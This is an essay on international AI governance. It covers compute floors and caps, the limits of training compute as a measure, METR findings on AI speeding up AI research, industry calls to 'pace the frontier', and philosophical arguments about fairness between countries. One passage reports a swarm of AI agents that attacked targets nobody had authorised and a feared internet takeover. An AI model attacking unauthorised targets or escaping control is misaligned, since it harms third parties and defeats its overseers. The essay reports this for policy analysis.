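The treaty could set a floor that gave every member the use of 10²⁶ operations, ten times what the follower has now. If the follower's compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level by itself in 1.7 years, after which the floor would add nothing. The treaty could instead set the floor at a tenth of the leader's compute, which would hold the lag at 1.7 years for as long as the leader's compute kept growing fourfold a year. But if a hundred countries claimed that much, the body would have to supply ten times as much compute as the leader had. The body could sustain a floor that rises with the leader's compute only if the floor were a very small fraction of it, or if countries shared the compute.

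A cap on the leader's growth can even hurt following countries. A country might train no large models and instead download the leader's a year after they come out. In five years, its newest model would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁹ operations to train if the leader's training compute quadrupled each year, but only 1.6 × 10²⁸ if a cap held the leader to doubling. The country would be a year behind in both cases, but under the cap its model would have received a sixteenth of the training compute. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, notes that some countries benefit more than others from faster development, which makes it harder for governments to agree on a pace.

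If the leading country sent the follower its model weights, the two could have equally capable AI overnight. But the follower could run far fewer copies, and the leader might have a better model within months.

### Why training compute is an imperfect measure

A regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure what a country's AI can do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Americans who want to "lead in AI" do not specify which capabilities they want to lead in, by how much or for how long, and that they neglect factories, energy and engineers. The drafters of a treaty aimed at equality would have to answer the same questions. They could simply compare training compute, but that would leave out at least four things.

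Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a cap lets the leader double its compute each year, and better algorithms also double what it gets from each operation. Its effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fourfold a year. If the follower quadruples its compute each year and learns the same algorithms at once, its effective compute grows eightfold a year and it catches up in 6.6 years, as before. If the leader keeps the algorithms secret and the follower finds none of its own, effective compute grows fourfold a year for both, and the follower never catches up. So a cap on compute works only if ideas spread, and it gives the leader a good reason to stop publishing them.

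Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer could obey a limit on training and then use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. Two separate trends fitted the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. It is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from longer answers, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning in the same few months, a method in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

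Copying distorts the measure in the follower's favour. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The result can be much better than the developer's compute would suggest, because most of the learning was already done in training the stronger model. The answers are also a large dataset that crosses a border, so the proposed body could change the lag by allowing or forbidding this trade, even if no chips moved.

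The fourth omission is the work AI does in AI research, which is harder to observe from outside than the other three and may now matter more.

### How fast the frontier is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

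AI progress appears slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Regulators would therefore measure much faster progress under a treaty that defined capability by coding tests than under one that defined it by judgment.

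The online post *METR Time Horizons* argues that if abilities grow this quickly, progress may depend less on compute than people had thought, at least for now. The post also says the fast growth may be temporary, because developers may soon run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning. Even then, if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months, as in the older trend. A follower that missed such a burst would be almost two years behind at the old pace. The burst had not ended by November 2026.

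The best evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal test results, compute and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

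The size of the effect is less certain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect on researchers' output from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he makes a big assumption about quality.

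If the doubling is roughly right, a country whose researchers got no such help would fall further behind the leader even if both countries' compute grew at the same rate. Each year, the leader would make two years' progress at the old pace while the follower made one, so the gap would grow by a year's progress.

The effect of a cap on chips also depends on whether research can speed up without more of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort and produces better AI. Research also needs chips for experiments, so some economists expect extra labour to achieve little without extra compute. Davidson thinks that a doubling of speed rules out the strong form of this view, but that a shortage of compute could still become a problem later. A cap on chips will slow the leader down if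 that happens, but otherwise the leader could obey the cap and keep accelerating.

A regulator would have trouble telling whether AI progress was accelerating or had made a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump in otherwise steady progress, while its unreleased models clearly show acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better successors to itself.) Anthropic let METR see much of the internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Companies would be even less willing to share such evidence with a body that included their rivals' governments.

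### The calls to pace the frontier

Some leaders of the top AI companies now want a limit on speed, though for safety reasons. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers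 to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

By pacing he did not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
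2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of rival companies agreed within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also let outside evaluators in (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

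Others suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the essay argued for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up.

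Anthropic has since taken up part of that challenge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for about 8% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days for a third to a half of the time.

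### A cap for safety and a cap for balance

Amodei's plan would slow a leading country down without letting the followers catch up. He treats the American lead over China as time that American companies can spend on safety. He warns that if they slowed down by more than the lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is the reasoning of the race model, in which a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. This reasoning explains why he wants to keep export controls on chips while slowing development at home. Anthropic had already argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America should "decide not to make it easier" for China's ruling party to catch up.

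In the worked example, the leader could stop completely for 3.3 years before a follower growing fourfold caught up. Amodei would want the leader to restart before then, while a body aiming for equality would want it to wait until then. The real margin is much smaller. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If all of them copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China did not slow down, they would lose between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

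The two kinds of cap would also apply to different countries at different times. A safety cap depends on the model. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would block the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. An international version would treat a dangerous Brazilian model like a dangerous American one, and would let the American company continue once it had fixed the problem, however far ahead it was. A cap for balance depends on how far apart countries are in AI development, so it would restrict a leading country even if its models were safe, and would not restrict a country that was behind, even if its models were unsafe.

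A cap on compute is harder to justify as a way to balance development between countries than as a way to prevent dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments use compute controls only against risks serious enough to warrant acting in advance. An AI that could take over the internet would clearly qualify, but a gap between countries would qualify only if the gap itself were that dangerous, and the evidence for that is mixed.

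The waiting period on recursive self-improvement comes closest to serving both purposes. It would slow leaders more than followers, because it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which also gain the most from using AI in their research. It would also slow the progress that comes from this use of AI, which a limit on chips might not do. But it regulates how a company uses its own model internally, which a trade rule would not cover.

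### What trade rules could achieve

Trade rules are best suited to setting a floor for countries behind the leader. The body could reserve chips, cloud computing time or access to models for these countries, and check that the countries received them. If the floor were a fixed amount, the body would not need to know how fast the leader was moving.

Trade rules could also narrow the gap between countries in how fast their compute grows. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan and must cross a border to reach an American data centre, so quotas or levies could slow purchases by the United States, the current leader. Chips that China both makes and uses at home would not be affected. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development and changing its overall pace as separate uses of compute policy, and disagree about which of the measures they discuss would be desirable. A quota on chips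 would both redistribute development and change its pace, whether or not the body that set it intended to.

A limit on the time lag would be easier to write into rules on model weights than into rules on chips. For instance, the treaty could require leading countries to license their models to all members after two years. In the worked example, the leader's two-year-old model took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, six times what the follower can manage on its own. At present, such a rule would need a limit of a few months to achieve much, since anyone can already download models only some months behind the frontier. A shorter limit would give developers less time to find out whether a model was safe to license.

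Trade rules cannot make countries equally capable in AI, because they cannot supply experienced researchers or make a company reveal its algorithms. A company can also use a better model in its own research for months before it sells anything abroad.

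## The fairness arguments and the objections to them

If an international body reserved chips for Kenyan universities, or limited how many the United States could buy, other buyers would have to wait or pay more. Supporters of such rules therefore need to show that countries that are behind in AI have a moral claim to them. Philosophers have made a fairly strong case that everybody should benefit from AI. It is much harder to show that every country should develop AI at the same speed, and the best attempts to derive this from the first claim support a guaranteed minimum more than an equal pace.

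### Five grounds for a share in the benefits

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for generations to protect their business, and more than a century passed before someone else published a similar design. When Nils Bohlin of Volvo invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let rival carmakers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

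*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the two inventions to introduce the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call technology "advanced" if it changes many parts of life and could do enormous good, and they expect AI to fit this definition. They argue that an opportunity to benefit is not enough, because a farming app does nothing for a farmer in Malawi who has no electricity. They leave open whether the benefit should come as cheap products, public services or money, and they treat a right to help govern the technology as a separate matter. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits of its technology.

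Their argument from human rights has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to the essentials of a decent life, such as food, health care and schooling.
2. When people lack these, whoever is able to help may have a duty to do so, especially if their own government fails them.
3. A technology is sometimes the only way to provide the essentials, or the best way available.
4. People who lack the essentials then have a claim to that technology.

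Step 3 is doubtful for AI at present. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that few rights depend on AI yet, though it can help predict extreme weather. They reply that what a right entitles people to expands with technology. Nobody could claim a vaccine before vaccines existed, but a health service without them today would be failing its patients. They also point to mobile phones, which have improved trade, schooling and public health in poor countries where aid and institutional reform often stall. But the claim only justifies ensuring that people have the essentials, and gives no reason to narrow the leading country's advantage after that.

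Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. People who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and sharing AI widely would be extraordinarily good. One objection is that AI is very expensive to develop. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. The objection is stronger against sharing chips, since a chip sent to one country is unavailable to others, than against sharing a finished model, since the developer has already paid for the training and another copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

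The argument from luck starts with the fact that nobody chooses where to be born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before five as one born in a rich country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and if technology strongly affects how people's lives go, then fortunate people should use technology to make people's chances more equal. A critic can accept that the world is unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to correct unfairness they did not cause. Another might ask why the remedy should be AI rather than cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply partly that rich countries are not sending enough cash, so some of the responsibility passes to whoever controls the technology. That makes AI a second-best remedy, and many villages would still benefit more from a vaccination programme than from a data centre.

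The fourth ground is that knowledge is a common inheritance. AI developers rely on centuries of shared work, from the logic of Leibniz and Boole to publicly funded universities, and people who profit from a joint undertaking should give something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that merely receiving a public benefit does not oblige anyone to pay for it. Someone who enjoys a street musician's playing while waiting for a bus owes the musician nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive listeners, because they deliberately gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. It is less clear what a fisherman on a remote island has contributed to that knowledge, but they answer that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the best practical course is to share with everyone. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how large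 the shares should be.

The last argument is about the world economy, whose rules ought to be fair because they shape people's lives and few people can escape them. The rules seem unfair, since hunger affects about 650 million people, stunted growth affects 150 million children, and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries while harming those in poor ones. Companies that gain from this system share a responsibility to put it right, and AI gives them an unusually powerful way to do so. Of the five arguments, this one bears most directly on a trade regulator. It depends on the disputed idea that principles of justice apply between countries as they do within them.

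### What contributors can claim

In July 2026 two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, objected at a UN meeting on AI governance that poorer countries supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have little power to shape it or benefit from it (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The labour includes labelling, in which workers mark up images or rate a model's answers so that the model can learn from them. The coalitions want AI agreements to follow the climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones do more.

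The contribution argument is that people who help make something valuable should get a fair share of what it earns, and that people in following countries help make AI but get less than that. The usual reply is that they have already received their share. A bricklayer who builds a factory gets a wage and has no claim to its later profits, and a Kenyan data labeller seems to be in the same position.

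Paying data labellers a wage settles the matter only if the bargain was fair. Leslie, Katell and colleagues argue in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) that a history of economic inequality, high entry costs and the concentration of computing infrastructure have left low- and middle-income countries exposed to exploitative data projects. People whose writing or photographs ended up in a training dataset often made no bargain, so the reply about wages does not apply to them, and the argument is stronger for data than for labelling.

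Even so, contribution is a poor basis for balance between countries. English makes up a large part of most text datasets, so payment in proportion to data would send much of the money to the United States and Britain, and very little to Chad. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, notes that views of this kind generally leave out children, future generations and anyone else who cannot contribute. The argument does support payment for the data and work that people supply, though countries disagree about who owns the data and who could collect the money. A country might also spend that income on roads instead of chips, so the payments would not necessarily speed up its AI development.

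### Rules made by a few

The procedural argument is that AI affects nearly everyone, and people should have a say in rules that seriously affect them. At present a few governments and companies make the important decisions, so other people have little reason to regard the results as legitimate. For example, a ministry in Nairobi may have to change its plans because of an American export rule that no Kenyan voted on.

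*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratising AI": letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading control over decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, if the public wants a dangerous model restricted, restricting it will stop some people from developing AI. Seger and colleagues give priority to control over decisions because they think wider use, wider development and profit-sharing are good only when they match the interests and values of the people affected.

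This argument therefore supports giving following countries a say in decisions, but not any particular number of chips. In a fair vote, countries that mostly download the leader's models might even choose to let the leader develop AI faster.

It is also a problem for the proposed body. If Washington and Beijing wrote the treaty and everyone else had to sign or lose access to chips, a few countries would again be making rules for the rest. Wider membership would help, but a delegate from a dictatorship does not necessarily represent the people who live there. Seger and colleagues suggest supplementing governments with assemblies of people chosen by lot to represent a population, even that of the whole world.

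### Does justice stop at the border?

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, denies that inequality between countries is unjust in the way that inequality within a country can be. He accepts a humanitarian duty to help people who are starving or in danger, wherever they live, but thinks a duty to justify inequality arises only among people who share a state. As Abizadeh (2007) reconstructs the view in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, this second duty arises only when an institution forces rules on people and does so in their name. The American government makes Americans pay taxes and obey property law, and it claims to act for them, so it owes them a justification if the results are very unequal. It does not claim to act for Kenyans. On this view, Kenyans might be owed help predicting a flood, but they could not complain of injustice merely because the United States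 has far more chips.

One reply is that international institutions already exercise the kind of power Nagel has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) describes an argument by Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel that countries cannot realistically leave the WTO, because leaving would cut them off from world markets, and that the WTO therefore makes rules that bind their citizens directly. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts Nagel's premise about authority for the sake of argument and still concludes that the WTO has enough authority to raise questions of justice.

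Abizadeh attacks the second condition. If a government owes justice only to people in whose name it acts, it can escape that duty by ruling them through force alone, without claiming to represent them. Colonial rule would then be exempt. Nagel responds that colonial governments did in a sense act in their subjects' names, since they expected those subjects to uphold the laws. Abizadeh answers that some cases of pure force must remain, and that under this condition a tyrant would become less open to the charge of injustice as his rule came closer to slavery. American chip controls are a milder example. They can apply to chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The United States does not claim to act for those companies or their customers, but it would be odd if that made the controls easier to justify.

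Nagel's view would also make the case for a new body circular. Once the body existed and could force rules on people, its members might owe each other fairness, but that duty cannot be the reason for creating it. Abizadeh avoids this problem by distinguishing an institution that must exist before duties of justice arise from one that people need in order to fulfil duties they already have. Justice may require governments to build the second kind. Nagel himself thought that global justice might have to begin with powerful but illegitimate institutions, which people could then try to reform. A chip agreement that mainly suited the two leading countries might be such a beginning.

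If justice does reach across borders, it still may not require countries to develop AI at equal speed. John Rawls, whose work started the modern debate, proposed a duty to help poor or badly governed societies only until they could maintain decent institutions of their own, which resembles a guaranteed minimum. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge wanted to go further and apply Rawls's "difference principle" to the whole world, though he had intended it only for a single society. Under this principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Even this standard, one of the most demanding in the debate, would allow an enormous American lead in AI, provided that the lead left the world's poorest people better off than any workable alternative would.

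### From benefiting to building

If every hospital in Peru had free, permanent access to an excellent American model, Peruvians would get the kind of benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend, even if nobody in Peru developed AI. Someone who thinks Peru would still have a complaint needs a further argument, and there are three plausible ones.

The first complaint is that Peru would be dependent. In practice, an American government could break the promise of "for ever". The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are not free if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does, as with a slave who has a gentle master. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this idea of non-domination as a possible further ground for sharing technology, but don't develop it. A modest fallback of chips and downloaded models would meet this complaint, even if Peru stayed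 years behind.

Dependence is a reason to limit the gap itself only where power comes from being ahead of other countries. Rawls allowed that inequality between countries would be objectionable if it stopped them from negotiating treaties as equals. A leading country might use its AI to read other delegations' messages and predict what they will concede, and a data center in Lima would not protect Peru's negotiators very well. This seems to be the best argument for narrowing the gap. But it depends on how large an advantage AI gives in negotiations, and better encryption might be a less burdensome remedy than slowing the leading country.

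The second argument is self-determination. A model that teaches history or drafts court documents reflects many choices about what a good answer is, and a country that only uses foreign models leaves those choices to foreigners. Seger and colleagues report that Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended open models by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. Countries can make many of these choices without training frontier models. The company Hugging Face, for example, coordinated more than a thousand volunteers around the world, with French government funding, to build BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. Self-determination is also an argument against a cap, since Americans could say that they should decide how much to invest in AI.

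The third argument is that taking part in science is valuable in itself, a view that has some support in human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and a binding covenant of 1966 includes a similar right. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets this as a right to take part in science as well as to enjoy the results. The committee notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration use words meaning "participate" where the English text has "share". It wants developed countries to support research and training in developing ones, and it wants international agreements to help those countries produce their own knowledge. Yu (2025), in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science*,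 also reads the comment as supporting development.

The right to take part in science does not give a country the right to keep up with others in AI. *Considering the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress* explains that the right does not mean everyone should suddenly become a high-level researcher. A student in Nairobi who can run experiments on a university cluster is taking part in science, even if Kenya's best model is three years behind America's. The right's legal force is also limited, because the committee's comments are authoritative interpretations rather than treaties, and the United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

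The same comment makes a cap harder to justify. The committee accepts limits on science only if they are set out in law, promote the general welfare and restrict rights no more than necessary. A floor restricts research less than a cap, so a body that wanted a cap would first have to show that a floor was not enough. Export controls may face a similar problem, since the committee treats legal changes that reduce international scientific collaboration as backward steps that need special justification.

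All three arguments support some ability to build and adapt AI, but none shows that Peru should develop AI as fast as the United States.

### Who would still pay for AI?

Companies spend billions on AI because they expect to keep much of what it earns. If a treaty gave the results away, they might spend less, leaving less to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers should get a fair return, and that some people can deserve more than others. They reject only the idea that developers may keep all the benefits. The Universal Declaration's article on sharing in science strikes a similar balance by also protecting authors' material interests.

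The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A fund that bought chips for Kenya at the market price would give chip makers another customer. A rule that made companies license their models to everyone after two years would probably cost them little, because most models lose their commercial value sooner. If the delay were only two months, developers would have good reason to worry. A cap on the leader would discourage investment most directly, but a cap is more or less meant to reduce what the leader spends on AI. People who want AI to slow down for safety reasons would count that as an advantage.

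The way chips are allocated would also affect incentives in countries that are behind in AI. If the body gave more chips to countries that were further behind, a government that spent its own money on universities and power stations would lose part of its allocation as it caught up. A minimum allocation that was fixed, or that depended on national income, would avoid penalising that government.

### A rule that slows the leader and helps nobody

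Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows because the better-off lose something and nobody else gains. A treaty would do this if it halved the computing power the United States may use and the unused chips were never made. The gap between countries would be smaller, but nobody in Kenya or Peru would gain anything.

Parfit objected to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. People who hold this belief have to say that a disaster is in one way good if it makes rich people as poor as everyone else, even though it helps no one. They would also have to say that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, purely because it would make them equal with the blind. Parfit thought many people would find this absurd.

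Most egalitarians reply that they also care about how well off people are, so they would never recommend such a policy on balance. Parfit (2012) did not think this was enough. A moral theory can give the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome, and the objection is that equality achieved in this way has nothing in its favour.

A better defence is that inequality has bad effects. Parfit distinguished this from the view that inequality is bad in itself by imagining a "Divided World", whose two halves do not know of each other's existence. In one version half the people have a welfare of 100 and half have 200, and in the other everyone has 145. Bad effects cannot be the reason for preferring the second version, because neither half can harm or dominate the other. Someone who prefers it may think that inequality is bad in itself, or may be a prioritarian,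 who holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarians escape Parfit's objection, since they see nothing good in a loss that helps nobody. Unlike the two halves of the Divided World, real countries trade, spy on each other and compete, so slowing one of them can change how people in the others live.

The table applies the same kind of invented numbers to four possible rules.

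| Rule | Welfare in the leading country | Welfare in the following country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 200 | 100 |
| Cap, with the spare chips never made | 150 | 100 |
| Cap, with the spare chips going to the follower | 170 | 120 |
| Cap, when the follower relies on the leader's free models | 150 | 90 |

Only the second rule in the table is levelling down in Parfit's sense. The third is redistribution, which the arguments from luck and need can support even though total welfare falls slightly. The last is worse than levelling down because the follower also loses, since it has worse models to download.

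Holding back the leader does help the follower with one kind of good, which *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) calls "positional". The value of a positional good depends on having more of it than other people. For example, if every voter gets twice as many votes, nobody gains power. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that education is partly positional, because job applicants compete with each other. Freiman disagrees because better-educated people also create jobs, and he thinks the worse off will usually gain more from growth than from taking from the better off.

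By this test, AI for diagnosing tuberculosis is not positional, because a Kenyan patient is no worse off when American patients have a better system. AI for breaking into other countries' computers is largely positional, since the defender's safety depends on how good the attacker is. Commercial AI is somewhere in between. A call centre in Manila can lose customers to an American rival with better AI, but cheap AI may also help other Filipino companies to grow. The argument for slowing the leader is therefore mostly about military and political power, where it is unclear whether close rivals are safer than unequal ones.

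### Rich countries that lag and governments that repress

Norway does not train frontier models, so it counts as a following country. Yet most of the fairness arguments would entitle it to little, because Norwegians have the essentials and are among the luckiest people in the world in their place of birth. Norway can also afford chips. If its voters prefer to spend the money on something else, Rawls's view would be that other countries should respect that choice and need not compensate Norway for the result.

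A rich country may still have a complaint if it wants to buy chips and cannot. Japan and Switzerland, which had only older chips in their public clouds in 2023, could reasonably ask for a say in the rules and the right to buy on the same terms as an American company, but not for free chips. A body that allocated chips only by the gap in AI development would treat Norway like Malawi, so it would also need to consider income.

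Rawls's point about choice is harder to apply to poor countries, because many of their citizens never chose the government whose decisions left them behind. For example, children in a dictatorship are not responsible for how much it spends on education.

Suppose an authoritarian government asks for 5,000 chips for its health service, and everyone expects it to use some of them to identify protesters on camera. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think human rights limit how anyone may use technology, and they want restrictions on AI that helps authoritarian states watch their citizens. People living under a dangerous government still have a claim to better health care, but that does not mean the government should receive the chips.

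A hospital network could rent computing power from a data centre abroad, and the operator could cut it off if it started processing faces from street cameras. But the hospitals would then depend on a foreign supplier, and avoiding that dependence was one of the main reasons for wanting chips at home. Chips that no foreign government can switch off protect a country from coercion, but they also make it harder to stop its own government from misusing them. The body would have to decide case by case which of these risks to accept, and it would have to guard against members calling a rival repressive just to deny it chips. The same standard should apply to leading countries, which have far more computing power to misuse.

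### Claims of states and claims of persons

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that the claims to benefit from AI belong to individuals, but a treaty would mostly give rights and duties to states, which can produce odd results. If every member received 10,000 chips, Luxembourg would have one chip for roughly every 70 people and India one for roughly every 145,000. National averages can also hide who benefits, since a country's AI industry may grow quickly while its villages get nothing.

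Some of the fairness arguments apply to states, or at least to peoples. A person cannot negotiate a treaty or decide what language a country's courts use, so claims to equal standing and self-determination belong to a community. Claims based on need, luck or contribution belong to individuals, and a government is at best a way to deliver what they can claim. The development gap is a comparison between states, so it is a reasonable measure for communities' claims but a poor one for individuals' claims.

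Whether a cap is set per country or per person also affects who would have to slow down. The United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and about thirty times as much per person. The same cap for every country might restrict both of them. A cap proportional to population that halved the American total would let China's grow about fifteenfold.

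## Regulating trade in large datasets

Unlike a chip, a dataset can be in many data centres at once. If a Kenyan university sends its crop photographs to a company in California, it still has the photographs, and the copy costs almost nothing to make. Economists call such goods non-rival. A floor for data would be much cheaper than a floor for compute, since the same file could go to every member country. But data is harder to control than chips, because a buyer can pass on a copy without the seller noticing.

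Data is hard to price as well, because its value depends on what the buyer combines it with. A million X-rays are of little use without the diagnoses, and a developer that already has ten million X-rays gains little from another million. Ten billion word pieces would be a huge collection in most languages, but would add only 0.1% to a training set of 10 trillion. Buyers also have to see a dataset to judge it, and may no longer need to buy it once they have seen it.

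Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, points out that outsiders know little about the supply, demand or value of most data. Developers of large language models use data they own or have bought, along with text they scrape (collect with software) from public websites. Much of this data is personal or copyrighted. Scraping involves no sale, so a trade regulator would have no transaction to inspect.

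China has tried to organise markets for data, with modest results. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, counts more than 20 state-led data exchanges. The oldest, in Guiyang, traded less than 5 million yuan a year before the government restructured it. By mid-2023 the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan, but three billion yuan is only about 0.05% of what China's data industry reportedly earned in 2024. Cory, a trade consultant and critic of Chinese data policy, blames security controls and unclear ownership. An international exchange would also face unclear ownership.

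### How much foreign data would help

Lack of access to foreign data is probably a smaller obstacle to building a general language model than lack of compute or skills, because anyone can collect public web text. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) treats chips, electricity and money as the main constraints, and concludes that Brazil and Mexico could train usable models below the frontier by running older chips for longer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power. Neither work measures how much faster a country would progress with more foreign data, so the comparison is rough.

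Data matters more when a government wants a model that works well for its own people. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, explains that the later stages of training need carefully chosen examples. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little or no text online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) links this shortage to poor model performance and slower adoption of AI, using data from 147 countries and accounting for income, electricity and internet access.

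A developer in Peru who wants a better Quechua model needs more Quechua text, and no large store of it exists abroad. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), weak infrastructure and a lack of skilled people make it harder for developers in poorer countries to collect and process local data. A right to foreign datasets would not help them do this, though money from licensing local datasets might.

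Foreign data does matter in weather forecasting. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) reports that a few large forecasting centres hold most of the training data. Models also learn to reduce errors mainly in places with many observations. Chad would therefore need more weather stations as well as access to the foreign archives.

Robotics may be another. Cory argues that robot developers are short of recordings of robots at work, not compute. By December 2025 China had announced more than 40 state-funded centres to make such recordings, and about two dozen were running. At one centre in Hubei province, people guide nearly a hundred humanoid robots through folding clothes and wiping tables hundreds of times a day. If Cory is right, access to this kind of data could affect which countries lead in robotics, while access to more web pages would not.

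### The rules countries have now

Most rules on sending data abroad are national. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) counts 452 policies on cross-border data in 2023, including 171 in high-income economies and 50 in low-income ones. More than 50 make transfers easier. Many of the others restrict them, for example by requiring companies to store data inside the country (data localisation).

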